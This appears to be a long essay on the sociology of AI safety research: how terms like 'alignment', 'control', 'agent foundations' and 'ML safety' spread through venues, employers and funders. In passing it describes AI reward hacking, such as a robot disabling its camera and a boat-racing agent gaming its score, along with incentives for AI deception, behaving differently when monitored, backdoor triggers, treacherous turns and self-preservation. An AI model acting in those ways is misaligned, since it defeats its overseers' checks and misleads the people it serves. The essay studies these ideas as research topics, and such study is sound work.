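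A second change followed on 21 January 2026. First-time authors previously needed only an email address from a reputable institution, but they now need an endorsement from somebody who already publishes on the archive in their field (Library Learning Space, 2026). Ralph Wijers, the astronomer who chairs the archive's editorial council, says the aim is to reduce a rising number of fraudulent submissions. According to *Math Endorsement*, an author in mathematics may get endorsement automatically if she has an institutional address and has claimed a paper that a co-author submitted. The Next Web also reports a one-year ban for authors who submit papers they haven't read.

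Independent researchers without an institutional address already had to find an endorser, so the January rule mainly removes an advantage that university newcomers had over them. Both groups now need someone established to vouch for them, which is a little like joining the Alignment Forum, though the archive's requirement is much lighter because one endorser is enough.

### New venues for theory

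Theorists have had the most trouble with conferences, and since 2024 some of them have been setting up their own venues. ILIAD, a conference on mathematical approaches to alignment, first met in Berkeley in August 2024, with about 120 people. The organisers then published some of the work as a collection and described how it went in *Proceedings of ILIAD* (2025).

The organisers wanted to bring the forums and academia together, and they began with what each side says about the other. Some academics consider alignment research sloppy and ignorant of earlier work, while some alignment researchers consider academics slow, obsessed with credentials, and unwilling to face the hard problems. The organisers found substantial truth in many of these criticisms.

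The first issue contained nine papers and took more than eight months. The organisers had assigned reviews to the authors at random, so people often had to judge work outside their expertise. For the second issue, the organisers planned to pay reviewers and finish within two months.

One paper from the 2025 conference shows what review can add to a forum idea. Abram Demski, who has worked at MIRI, wrote about updateless decision theory, under which an agent follows the plan it would have wanted to commit to before learning anything about its situation. Demski traces the theory to a 2009 proposal by Wei Dai. He tests whether the theory would choose itself, a criterion he traces to Yudkowsky in 2010, and says the first published proofs that it does date from 2025. The organisers printed an abstract by a reviewer, Daniel Herrmann, beside Demski's own. Herrmann warns that the theorems rest on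 strong assumptions and that readers who expect surprising mathematics may be disappointed, but he recommends the paper to anyone interested in how to evaluate decision theories. A reader from outside the community would learn more from this review than from the number of votes on a post.

"Agent foundations" now has its own conference series. *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU* invited about 35 people to the third conference, held at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2026. The topics included causality, learning theory and logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to unproven mathematical claims. The main ILIAD conference also continued, and *Announcing ILIADIII* planned for 150 to 200 people in August 2026. Theorists and experimentalists also meet at other events, such as the *London Alignment Workshop 2026*, where Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind discussed how to make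 theoretical alignment work more useful to empirical machine-learning researchers.

Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay, who manage the new journal, announced it in *An Alignment Journal: Coming Soon* earlier in 2026. They wanted work that deserves more rigorous assessment than a blog post gets but doesn't suit a machine-learning conference. They plan to pay reviewers, probably between $500 and $2,000 a paper, and hope eventually to publish within about a month of submission.

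| Where | Time to publication | Who judges the work first |
|---|---|---|
| LessWrong | Immediate | Nobody |
| Alignment Forum, for non-members | Up to three days | Moderators |
| Machine-learning conference | Three months at the fastest | Unpaid reviewers, many of them authors |
| First ILIAD proceedings | More than eight months | Other authors, assigned at random |
| The Alignment Journal | About a month, as a long-term goal | Paid reviewers chosen for each paper |

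The editors of *The Alignment Journal* set out its scope in September 2026, when they were accepting papers by invitation and planned to open submissions to everyone in October. A submission must make a claim that would still matter without any particular model, dataset or benchmark. The editors will reject benchmark papers without review, as well as research-agenda essays with little technical content. Many conference papers and forum posts would not meet this standard.

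Its boards draw on both communities. Christiano, an adviser, and Vanessa Kosoy, a senior editor who worked on MIRI's older agenda in 2016, both have profiles on the Alignment Forum. The editors list no forum profile for Benjamin Van Roy, a Stanford professor who leads a team at Google DeepMind, or Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician on OpenAI's safety team who won a Fields Medal this year.

When the founders first announced the journal, a reader told them that the post seemed to be written for LessWrong rather than for researchers in general, citing phrases such as "counterfactually positive impact" and "credibly status-accruing". One of the founders replied that this was just how they tended to talk, and promised more conventional language. The September description uses none of the phrases the reader listed. It does include "agent foundations", on the same line as decision theory and game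 theory, although the first announcement had used the plainer "theory of agents". The editors evidently regard the label as a technical term that academics will accept, or at least expect the right authors to see it and submit.

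## Training, employer and funding

Where a researcher publishes depends a good deal on her employer, and employers choose people partly for their training. Her training or her employer could explain why she uses one label rather than another. But people also choose their courses and jobs, often for the same reasons they choose their research, so the effects of training and employment are hard to isolate.

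### Degrees and mentors

When Richard Ngo joined DeepMind in 2018, Shane Legg, one of its founders, had recently set up two teams that took AGI seriously. According to Ngo's history, *What just happened?*, the safety team mainly hired people without conventional machine-learning backgrounds. The other team, which some colleagues nicknamed the "danger team", worked on AGI and consisted mostly of engineers, because too few of the company's research scientists wanted to focus on it.

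A survey of DeepMind that year would have found a correlation between unusual training and safety research. According to Ngo, the training didn't cause the interest in safety. Few people with the usual training took AGI seriously, so a team that did had to recruit elsewhere.

He is recalling one team, and the pattern may since have faded. Naomi Saphra told Transformer that safety is now a "super, super hot topic" and that universities have no shortage of students for it. Transformer also reports a steep rise in applications to MATS, but not whether the applicants studied machine learning, philosophy or something else.

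Degrees also don't explain one of the best-known changes of label. Christiano moved from agent foundations to prosaic alignment before he finished his doctorate, which he did in 2017 according to Filan, so his training was the same throughout.

Newcomers often learn a label from a mentor, along with a project. A commenter on Ngo's history described how this went wrong with AI control, the study of safeguards that should hold even if a model is trying to get around them. Redwood Research took up control for reasons that depended on its own situation and the state of the field. Many junior people then took it up without realising this, and the commenter thinks they largely wasted their time.

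The commenter blames small grants and short training programmes, which push people to start building things on about the third day. The commenter would have preferred trainees to spend six weeks reading Redwood's posts and writing down their thoughts, then two weeks proposing experiments for AI companies to run. Redwood could have passed the good proposals to its contacts there. The trainees may have feared that a mentor would disapprove of six weeks of reading, but the commenter suspects they were wrong.

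Another reader doubted that the average MATS participant still knows the main arguments about AI catastrophe well. Neither commenter offered figures, but if they are right, a trainee can pick up the label "control" from the people she meets and apply it accurately to her experiments without having decided whether she accepts the reasons for them. Doctoral students also inherit their supervisors' research problems, though they have years to discover that they disagree.

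Ngo now mentors several MATS participants as part of his work on agent foundations. In 2019 he was at DeepMind, helping to train virtual characters to follow instructions. Anyone he had mentored then would presumably have learned different terms for research methods.

### What each employer allows

Some AI company employees report having little more access to new models than academics do, according to Transformer. Jacob Hilton, who studied reinforcement learning at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, told Transformer that he had been fairly well insulated from the commercial side but expected that to be harder now.

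A former OpenAI employee described the company's review of papers and blog posts as an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff. Most comments from outside the research team concerned how a paper would look, and people became reluctant to start projects they didn't expect to get cleared. A former OpenAI researcher said that claims about how good AI would be had to meet a much lower bar than claims about its dangers.

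A commenter on *What just happened?* who joined DeepMind's communications and policy group in 2018 recalled similar caution. The group wanted good publicity or none. It coached researchers to answer questions about existential risk by calling such talk unhelpful alarmism from science fiction, saying that DeepMind's AI would be safe by design, and moving on to health or climate. Changing the guidance took months of internal lobbying. The resistance came from middle managers rather than senior leadership, and it weakened as safety became more respectable.

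For anyone studying labels from public documents, DeepMind's statements from those years would document its communications policy well but would be poor evidence of what its safety researchers called their work in informal conversation.

Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, wrote in the same comments that he publishes less than he used to. Some of his work is too dull to write up because it applies an obvious technique to Anthropic's own training system. Some of it would reveal trade secrets. Some would make models more valuable, so to publish it he would have to argue with colleagues who care more about the commercial race. He conceded that publishing less was perhaps a bad sign about his choice of projects.

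People outside the companies also withhold research, but because it might help others build more capable AI. MIRI decided at one point not to disclose its research by default for this reason. According to Ngo, an independent researcher known as Janus discovered chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, more than a year before the technique became mainstream. As Ngo understands it, she didn't publicise it widely for the same reason.

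Non-profits and independent researchers can choose their subjects more freely, if a donor will fund the work. University researchers have that freedom too, but the average doctoral stipend in computer science is about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI.

### How "alignment" came to cover better chatbots

Ngo's history traces, company by company, the change from prosaic alignment to pragmatic alignment, which it describes as tolerating almost any argument for building better models. He borrowed "pragmatic", with apologies, from Dan Hendrycks, who had used "pragmatic AI safety" for his own programme.

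At OpenAI the change began with proposals for scalable oversight. Around 2018 there were three main ones:

- Christiano's *iterated amplification*, which combines many AIs that imitate people into a more capable system
- Geoffrey Irving's *debate*, in which AIs argue in front of a human judge
- Jan Leike's *recursive reward modelling*, in which AIs help people to judge the work of other AIs

The engineering that followed was mostly reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Christiano's theory had relied on the safety of imitating people, but the papers added RLHF because it performed better. Meanwhile Dario Amodei, who then led OpenAI's safety team, was pushing to build larger language models, arguing in part that people needed a model good enough to discuss human values with. As Ngo understands it, Christiano opposed this internally and Irving supported it.

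DeepMind had been training agents in simulated worlds because it believed intelligence needs something like a body. Irving, who came from OpenAI, argued that language already contains what embodied people have learned. In 2020 he and a colleague began work on DeepMind's first large language model. He then led the work to train a chatbot named Sparrow using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Demis Hassabis, who runs the company, later said, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

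"A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment", Anthropic's first paper, aimed for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant and argued that, with capable models available, it was time to work on alignment directly. Ngo points out that no such assistant existed to align, so Anthropic built one. He finds it absurd to describe building Claude's predecessor as tackling alignment directly. In the company's later work, "harmless" also came to include avoiding offensive language and bias, which a social media company would have called content moderation. Ngo considers much of this political censorship.

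In a comment, Ngo gave a simplified account of how the word "alignment" came to cover more kinds of research. In this account, type 1 research aims directly at the hard parts of alignment, type 2 is meant to lead to more type 1, and type 3 is meant to lead to more type 2. MIRI's work was type 1, as was Christiano's before he joined OpenAI. At OpenAI, Christiano defended his feedback work as type 2, and people came to see it as typical alignment research. Amodei defended larger models as type 3 because they would help people like Christiano, and so he came to seem a typical example of someone who cares about alignment. The label passed from each type to the next without anyone having to show that type 1 research resulted.

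A common argument about "overhang" made the chain easier to extend. If developers hold back while computer chips keep improving, a later system might leap ahead suddenly, so it may be safer to use up the easy gains now. Ngo objects that people applied this argument to whichever part of AI they wanted to speed up. One reader replied that Ngo had misread it. Its defenders accept that working on capabilities now brings dangerous AI sooner, but they expect the last stretch to take longer because there will be fewer chips, and they think most useful safety work will happen then. The reply is coherent, but under it almost any advance in AI could qualify as a contribution to safety.

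Ngo's view has some quantitative support. A co-author of *Safetywashing* reported in the comments that about half of the safety benchmarks the team tested correlated strongly with models' general capabilities, including benchmarks of alignment with human preferences. On those tests, a developer could report progress on "alignment" just by training a more capable model. The correlation can't show what the researchers were trying to do, however, and another reader's question about whether the result held for models from 2025 and 2026 went unanswered.

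### Christiano's defence and Marks's reply

Christiano had answered some of this before Ngo wrote. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, published two months after ChatGPT appeared, Christiano (2023) defended his work on human feedback between 2017 and 2020, but said that such research isn't automatically good for the world. He wanted people to reject the vague association between progress on RLHF and progress on alignment. He and Ngo largely agree on the use of the word.

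They disagree about the consequences. Christiano thought that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it on examples of good conversations instead of using RLHF. He added that avoiding RLHF would at best create an overhang, because people would underestimate AI for longer and then speed up abruptly.

A critic commenting on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* estimated that ChatGPT, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value, had done as much for AI capabilities as about $10 billion of investment. The critic credited most of that effect to RLHF. Another commenter thought RLHF would probably have been developed even without its safety-minded inventors, since John Schulman's team would have built it or something as good.

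As evidence that RLHF mattered, Ngo cited an OpenAI result in which people preferred the answers of a model trained with feedback to those of a GPT-3 model with more than a hundred times as many parameters. Beth Barnes objected that the smaller model had probably learned the tastes of the people who rated it. Ngo at first thought this made little difference, then conceded that it might shrink the gap considerably. He still found it suspicious that Christiano, who had published the result, left it out of his defence.

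Ngo conceded more when a reader mentioned that Yudkowsky, a critic of the companies, had praised an early paper that used human feedback. Yudkowsky liked that the paper measured how the method broke down when pushed too hard. Ngo said this moved him a little towards thinking that RLHF had been a reasonable bet that only looks bad in hindsight.

Marks, the Anthropic team leader, gave the longest reply to Ngo. He said that alignment and capabilities aren't really separate subjects, so a scientist who studies either will keep running into questions about the other. He also defended starting with RLHF because it gives later experiments a baseline. If researchers test whether debate helps people supervise an AI without first measuring what simple human feedback achieves, they might credit debate with an improvement that came entirely from the feedback.

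As he read about Christiano's decisions, Marks kept thinking that he would have done the same. He agreed that he should change course if those decisions had made things worse, but he wasn't convinced that they had. He said that many of the most visible faults of AI products are alignment failures, so any real progress on alignment will help sell them. He also thought that today's models could do far more damage than they do, but mostly refrain.

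Late in the exchange, Marks restated one of Ngo's arguments. Even if Marks's research is good, doing it under the name "AI safety" lends credibility to that name, which companies then use to recruit people for work he thinks is harmful. Marks thought the argument made a lot of sense, but he still declined to disown the label because he prefers to write about research and stay out of quarrels between groups.

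Ngo replied that disowning the label wouldn't solve the main problem. He wanted to know why people had been so bad at noticing when others used it for their own ends. Both men talked about "AI safety" as something people belong to and can leave, though their scientific dispute was about something else.

### Did the job change the label?

Pragmatic alignment could have spread in two ways. Researchers might have joined the companies and then come to think like their colleagues, or the companies might have hired people who already thought that way. The staff's current views would look the same in both cases, so the useful evidence is what people believed before they joined.

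| Researcher | Earlier view or work | Move | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Makes the case for preparing for prosaic AI in 2016 | Joins OpenAI after his doctorate in 2017 | Works on human feedback, then leaves for theory at ARC |
| Irving | Argues at OpenAI that language is enough to teach a model about the world | Moves to DeepMind | Starts its first large language model |
| Leike | Proposes recursive reward modelling at DeepMind | Moves to OpenAI in 2021, and later to Anthropic | Still argues for using AI to do alignment research |
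| Ngo | Trains agents on DeepMind's safety team | Joins OpenAI in 2021 and later leaves | Works on agent foundations |

Christiano, Irving and Leike seem to have chosen jobs that suited their views. Christiano's case is the best documented, because he wrote his essay before he took the job, so we needn't rely on his memory. Irving seems to have had more influence on DeepMind than it had on him.

But these are leaders, and people hired for their ideas are the least likely to pick up new ones at work. The junior researchers who copied Redwood's control agenda are a better example of influence, and there are many more people like them.

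Ngo gives his own experience as an example of influence. He says prestige was a large part of why he joined OpenAI. Once there, he was reluctant to doubt its chief executive, Sam Altman, who argued that faster progress would reduce an overhang. He was shocked to learn later that Altman also planned to raise huge sums for chip factories, which would make the supposed overhang worse. Ngo also realized that he had once downvoted a forum post for fear of offending OpenAI.

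He started with very different work and gradually took up agent foundations. But by his own account, some rationalists had been wary of him while he was seeking power, which is partly why he didn't yet have the mentors he has now. His project, friends and employer all changed, so we can't tell from his case which of them changed the label.

Jan Kulveit, who works with the Alignment of Complex Systems group (ACS) in Prague, thinks most people's beliefs drift until a well-paid job seems harmless or even helpful. A commenter who used to work on OpenAI's reinforcement learning team is a partial exception. While there, he told colleagues that the safety case for WebGPT, the browsing model that led to ChatGPT, was obviously poor, though its builders disagreed. He stayed off the project and studied how measures of success fail when a system optimises them too hard.

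Another reader pointed out that Christiano and Hilton both left OpenAI to work on theory at ARC, which is surprising if money and importance decide what people believe. Ngo answered that the extra benefits of staying at a company shrink after a few years. He may be right, but that explanation isn't easy to test if it can account for both staying and leaving.

The reasons people give for leaving are more informative. Irving has said that he thinks the arguments for safety work at the companies are correct in many cases, but that he found them "uneasy to live in day to day". He moved to the British government's AI Security Institute, though his opinion of the arguments had hardly changed.

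### What a label is worth to an applicant

Funders' vocabulary matters more when there are few funders. Suppose an independent researcher sends the same project description to every funder in her field. Each funder has a 10% chance of accepting it if it uses unfamiliar words and a 30% chance if it uses that funder's favourite label. If there is only one funder, adopting its label triples her chances.

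Suppose a researcher applies to ten funders who decide independently. Each has a 10% chance of saying yes, except that one funder's chance rises to 30% if her project carries the label. The chance that at least one says yes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, without the label and 1 − 0.7 × 0.9⁹, or 73%, with it, so she can call her project more or less what she likes. If the funder who cares about the label were the only one, using it would raise her chance from 10% to 30%. These numbers are invented, but the label matters less in the first case only because there are more funders.

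AI safety is somewhere between the two cases. The effective altruist donors behind many of the non-profits also fund many of the training programmes, including MATS and ARENA, and Transformer describes them as a tight circle. A trainee may therefore encounter the same preferences in her first course and her first grant application. Hendrycks, who isn't neutral because he runs a rival programme, attributes the boom in mechanistic interpretability to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and "associated grantmakers".

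The ACS group's experience shows how working without a popular label can put researchers at a disadvantage. At a retreat in early 2023, its members discussed why language models were weak at long tasks and what would help, such as giving the models space to write down their thoughts. These looked like easy ways to make AI more capable, so the group published nothing about them and continued studying agents made up of other agents.

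Kulveit thinks ACS might have grown and made its members richer and better known if it had pursued the ideas as research on the overhang of hidden capabilities in language models. Instead, ACS had trouble keeping staff and finding money between 2023 and 2025. Its funding has risen in 2026, and it is now growing reasonably fast.

Kulveit attributes the group's difficulties to the fact that nobody gets credit for steps not taken. Another commenter estimated from past grants that the group had received about $2 million, and agreed that credit for restraint is hard to award, since anyone can claim not to have done something. Kulveit is describing his own organisation, and its difficulties may have had other causes as well, but any group would find it awkward to cite an idea it kept quiet about in a grant application.

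Adopting a label has risks. Redwood has turned much of its attention from control to other subjects, so a newcomer who built her reputation on "control" may find that the people she was following have moved on. She may also become less willing to criticise the people who use the label and award the grants. Ngo thinks many in the field can't consider alternatives because they want to keep their place in its networks of "power, money, and ideological security". He admits he can say so partly because of the money and attention he gained at OpenAI.

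For some independent researchers, the main benefit is having a title. One commenter who cares a great deal about AI safety said they still needed a grant and an official title to do anything significant, and mentioned wanting a title that would make sense to new acquaintances and to a parent.

How much a label helps a researcher also depends on the social circle. One reader complained that the field ignores Scott Garrabrant, a leading agent foundations researcher, in favour of people who have worked at AI companies. This reader searched YouTube and found a great many talks and podcasts for Ngo, but only a couple of presentations for Garrabrant. Someone who organises retreats replied that working at an AI company damages a person's reputation in those circles, and that Garrabrant would be much more likely to be invited. Others suggested that his work is too technical for podcasts, or that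 he might not enjoy them.

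## How "ML safety" was presented to mainstream researchers

Most university researchers in machine learning had little reason to learn terms coined on LessWrong, so anyone who wanted them to work on AI catastrophe had to describe the problems differently. Two papers, from 2016 and 2021, did this. By 2016, the older community had already changed its own terms more than once, for reasons that had little to do with outsiders.

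### From "Friendly AI" to "alignment"

Yudkowsky's early name for the goal, "Friendly AI", covered both working out what people value and building an AI that would act on it. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* instead used the term "the control problem" for keeping a superintelligent AI from acting against the interests of its builders. MIRI's agenda of the same year called a smarter-than-human system "aligned with human interests" if it reliably pursued beneficial goals, and MIRI came to use "aligned" in place of "Friendly".

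Christiano at first followed Bostrom's terminology and named his blog "AI Control". In 2017 Rob Bensinger of MIRI started an email discussion among about a dozen people who often used these terms, and proposed "AI alignment" for what Bostrom called the control problem. Several people had complained about the word "control", and Christiano sympathised. He had no strong feelings about terminology, so he adopted the word the others preferred. He had used "alignment" before, but for the problem of building AI that shares human values.

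As Christiano explained in 2018, "control" and "alignment" differ slightly in meaning. The control problem is how to cope with an AI that may want something different from its operator, for example by locking the AI in a very secure box. Alignment means preventing that difference, so locking the AI in a box doesn't count as alignment. Redwood Research's work on control later covered roughly the part of Bostrom's control problem that "alignment" had left out.

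"Alignment" soon had two meanings. Christiano called an AI aligned with its operator if it was trying to do what the operator wanted. An AI that bought apples because it wrongly believed its operator preferred them to oranges was mistaken but still aligned. Wei Dai, who had proposed updateless decision theory, objected that MIRI used the word for a much larger field, which included how quickly an AI might gain abilities. So someone who had learned the word from MIRI would think Christiano's proposals were meant to solve far more than they were. Christiano replied that nearly all of MIRI's research fitted his narrower meaning, and that Dai was the main person he talked to who seemed to favour the broad one.

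Christiano changed terms because his colleagues did, though he could state the technical difference between the terms. His research stayed the same, so his correspondents would have been a better guide to his vocabulary than his research topic.

### A cleaning robot in place of a superintelligence

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) was written for people who train models. Three of its six authors were at Google Brain, and the others were at Stanford, Berkeley (Christiano) and OpenAI. The paper is about accidents, defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that may result from the poor design of real AI systems.

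"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" noted that public discussion of accidents had mostly been about extreme scenarios, such as a superintelligent agent with a badly specified objective. It argued that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents", and that doing so could lead to needlessly speculative, imprecise discussion. It didn't rule the scenarios out, and it said the problems on its list were likely to become more important as AI advanced. It described the work as useful against both short-term and long-term risks.

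The paper illustrates its five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans an office.

| Problem | What the robot might do | Where the design went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the quickest route | The objective leaves something out |
| Reward hacking | Switch off its own camera so that it sees no mess | The robot can satisfy the objective without doing the job |
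| Scalable oversight | Throw away a stray phone along with the sweet wrappers, because nobody can check every item | The objective is too expensive to check often |
| Safe exploration | Experiment with its mop and put it in an electrical socket | The robot learns by trying things |
| Distributional shift | Use strategies it learned in an office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous | The training didn't resemble the job |

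Some of these problems came from the older community. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mentions that others had informally discussed a version of the side-effects problem, MIRI's "domesticity", as "low impact agents". Amodei and colleagues turned it into something a machine-learning researcher could try to build by suggesting an *impact regularizer*, a penalty in the robot's objective for changing its surroundings. Regularizers are a standard tool in machine learning, usually a penalty that discourages a model from becoming too complicated.

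"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" explains why the obvious ways to penalise side effects fail. If you penalise a robot for any difference between the room now and the room when it started, it will try to stop other people from changing things. You could instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing, but doing nothing isn't always harmless, for instance if the robot is carrying a heavy box.

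A third idea is to limit the robot's *empowerment*, which measures in bits how precisely its actions control what happens next. If a robot can choose whether to press a button that cuts off electricity to a million homes, that choice counts as only one bit because there are only two options. Naively penalizing empowerment could even encourage the robot to smash a vase now to remove the option of smashing it later.

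This raises the same worry as a forum essay, but a graduate student who had never heard of MIRI could read it and start programming.

The paper discusses the older community in its section on related efforts, under the heading "Futurist Community". It credits the Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI with studying some of the same issues, in MIRI's case "at a more philosophical level", but says that neither had focused much on modern machine learning. It describes its own focus as the empirical study of practical problems. This was a fair description of MIRI's published work, though MIRI had announced its machine-learning programme the month before.

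The paper describes the futurists as a separate group, but Christiano belonged to both groups, and it says that informal posts by two of its authors inspired parts of it. Gieryn would probably call the passage boundary-work. It truthfully credits the paper's authors with the quality their readers valued most.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* became a standard list of safety problems. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compared three of the original paper's definitions with real cases and found that such frameworks neglect some aspects of the risks.

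### *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*

Five years later, Hendrycks, Carlini, Schulman and Steinhardt published what they called a revised and expanded collection of concrete problems. Schulman and Steinhardt had also co-written the 2016 paper, which was limited to accidents. The new collection added attackers, hackers and bad decisions by governments, all under the name "ML safety".

| Area | Problems | One of the paper's examples |
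|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Rare extreme events; attackers | In the 2010 Flash Crash, automated trading wiped out a trillion dollars of stock value within minutes |
| Monitoring | Detecting anomalies; getting models to report what they know honestly and with the right confidence; finding hidden behaviour | A face-recognition lock that lets in anyone who wears a certain piece of jewellery |
| Alignment | Learning human values; acting on them; preventing systems from gaming their targets; clarifying what people should value; avoiding unintended consequences | A program in a boat-racing game that scored highly by going the wrong way, catching fire and hitting other boats |
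| Systemic safety | Defending against cyberattacks; improving leaders' decisions | Cold War crises in which misunderstandings nearly led to nuclear war |

Soon after the paper appeared, Hendrycks called the last area "External Safety", but a later version of the paper used a different name.

Hendrycks and colleagues include in "alignment" the problem of working out what is right, which Christiano had deliberately left out. They suggest starting with a system that could do well in a philosophy olympiad. The older community had used "alignment" as the name for the whole subject, but in this paper it is one part of a larger field.

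"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" argues for starting safety work early, mainly with examples from engineering. A report for the US Department of Defense found that people make about 75% of the most critical safety decisions early in a system's development. The designers of the internet did not plan for security, and decades of patches have not fixed it. Competition can also lead companies to cut corners, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX, whose two crashes killed 346 people. The paper adds that solutions need to be tested by time as well as by experts. Kempe's published proof of the four colour theorem went unchallenged for years before somebody found a flaw.

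The paper never uses the word "extinction", and "existential" appears only in its bibliography, in the title of a paper by Critch and Krueger. The disasters it names are ones engineers would recognise, such as Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

The paper still contains many parts of the older community's argument. It says that advanced systems may have incentives to deceive, because deception could win them more human approval. It mentions simulated organisms that evolved to "play dead" while an experimenter was monitoring them, and compares them to Volkswagen's cars, which detected emissions tests. One sentence gives self-preservation and power-seeking as examples of unintended goals. A reader of *Superintelligence* could combine these into a familiar story of AI takeover, but the paper doesn't.

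"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" comes closest to discussing existential risk in an appendix that rates the importance of each problem from one to three dots. Work on a one-dot problem reduces the risk of catastrophes. Work on a two-dot problem directly reduces risks from "potential permanent catastrophes", and work on a three-dot problem directly reduces risks from "more plausible" ones. The risk of a catastrophe that is permanent for humanity is nearly what effective altruists call an existential risk, meaning a risk of extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's potential.

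The appendix also rates how neglected and how tractable each problem is. Effective altruists commonly use these three criteria to choose between causes. The paper doesn't mention this, and a computer scientist could find the criteria sensible without knowing where they came from. The acknowledgements thank Mark Xu, Beth Barnes and Jacob Hilton, all active in alignment research, and disclose that Hendrycks had fellowships from Open Philanthropy and the National Science Foundation. Readers who knew the older community could therefore have recognised its influence, but most readers would probably not have.

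### The same problems for effective altruists

In 2022 Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside described many of the same problems in "Pragmatic AI Safety", a series of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum. They criticised both of the main existing approaches, saying that the mathematical approach had made little progress and couldn't easily absorb many more researchers, and that companies' work on deep learning often made AI more capable. They proposed to complement these approaches by following the practices of machine learning, such as breaking a distant goal into small problems and measuring progress on each.

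The fifth post goes through the problems one at a time and discusses existential risk in full. In it, Hendrycks and Woodside say that Hendrycks and his co-authors wrote the 2021 paper for academics, many of whom "would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk".

Several ideas appear in both texts under different descriptions.

| For machine-learning researchers, 2021 | For effective altruists, 2022 |
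|---|---|
| Parts of a system can develop goals of their own, a common failure in complex systems | Mesa-optimisers: trained models whose goals differ from the goal of the training process |
| An attacker can hide a "backdoor" that makes a model misbehave when it meets a secret trigger | Practice for detecting a treacherous turn, in which an AI that has seemed harmless suddenly turns on people |
| Systems that reason about philosophy could help people correct their objectives | Protection against locking in bad values for ever |
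| Machine learning could detect intruders and patch insecure code | Fewer cyberattacks would mean less conflict between great powers, and so less pressure to build dangerous weapons |

The terms "mesa-optimiser" and "treacherous turn" would have marked a writer as a member of the AI safety community to anyone who knew its forums. In the 2021 paper, Hendrycks and colleagues introduce the idea of a mesa-optimiser with a maxim from *Systemantics*, John Gall's 1977 book about how systems fail, and cite the paper on mesa-optimisation in the next sentence. Hendrycks explained that they used systems theory because they expected other people to find it more convincing.

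The posts were also an attempt to bring existing research under the name of safety. Researchers had studied backdoors, also called trojans, for about five years. Hendrycks and Woodside remark that people didn't commonly associate this work with safety, which gave them an opportunity to steer it towards existential risk and to offer safety researchers a path to respectable careers. So besides giving forum ideas academic names, the posts gave academic topics a new purpose.

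### Anomaly detection in both texts

The two texts are easiest to compare on anomaly detection, where they recommend nearly the same research. An anomaly detector is a program that flags inputs unlike those it has seen before. To test one, a researcher might train a model on one collection of images, then check whether it gives higher anomaly scores to images from elsewhere than to new images from that collection. In 2021, detectors for large-scale images still couldn't reliably identify random noise as anomalous.

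| | 2021 paper | 2022 post |
|---|---|---|
| Existing work to build on | Detection of unfamiliar inputs | The same |
| Who does this already | Operators of nuclear power plants, aircraft carriers and air traffic control | Similar organisations, security teams and the human body |
| What a detector might catch | Malicious users, computer intrusions, changes in the environment | The same sorts of thing, and also deceptive AI, rogue AI, engineered microbes and new technologies that could destroy civilisation |
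| What success looks like | A detector that catches most hazards with few false alarms | A "watchdog" that detects rogue AI well before it does serious damage |
| A worry | Too many false alarms may make operators stop paying attention | By the time a detector notices a rogue AI, nobody may be able to stop it |

The differences are almost all in purpose. A student could run the image experiment because she worried about hospital software or about human extinction. Her results would be equally useful to readers with either concern, and her paper would count as ML safety either way. As the 2021 paper defines it, "ML safety" is a method label in a strong sense, because someone can do the work and use the name without any contact with the older community or its beliefs.

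The purpose may still affect which problems people choose. Adversarial robustness, the ability to withstand deliberate attacks, has two dots for importance in the paper and three in the post, which says that safe superintelligence requires high reliability. Value clarification, the philosophical problem, also rises from two to three. Anomaly detection stays at three for importance but falls from three to two for tractability. The lists and dates differ a little, so the authors may have changed their minds, but both increases in importance fit an audience that cares most about the very long term.

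The post also discusses whether safety research makes AI more capable at greater length than the paper does. The authors wanted researchers to show with measurements that a safety method didn't also improve general abilities, and they pointed out that some common measures can't show this.

One such measure is the Brier score, used to check whether a model's confidence is justified. A model is *calibrated* if, for instance, it is right 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the model's confidence and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better.

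Suppose that two models answer the same yes-or-no questions. Model A always says it is 70% sure and is right 70% of the time, and Model B always says it is 90% sure and is right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their scores differ:

- Model A: 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21
- Model B: 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09

Model B gets a better Brier score only because it is more accurate, so the score has the same weakness as the benchmarks that *Safetywashing* criticised. Hendrycks and Woodside recommend measures that isolate calibration, on which both models would do equally well.

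For the same reason, they didn't want safety researchers to train models on people's preferences between, say, two summaries, because "humans prefer smarter models". This would exclude much of the feedback work that became standard at the AI companies under the name of alignment, so their version of the label, whatever its social purpose, set a criterion that some research didn't meet.

### What Hendrycks said he wanted

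Hendrycks had stated his aims soon after the paper came out, in issue 167 of the Alignment Newsletter, a research digest for people interested in alignment. He wanted over a third of machine-learning researchers to work on safety. He thought the paper's problems needed thousands of researchers, far more than effective altruism could supply, and that the field should take AI at least as seriously as people take the safety of nuclear power plants.

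He didn't expect arguments about AGI to make the field grow fast enough, because research that concerned only AGI was "a nonstarter" for most academics and many people in industry. He also thought people who had never been persuaded to deal with existing risks would be harder to persuade about unfamiliar ones. He planned to attract researchers with interesting problems and to make safety work prestigious.

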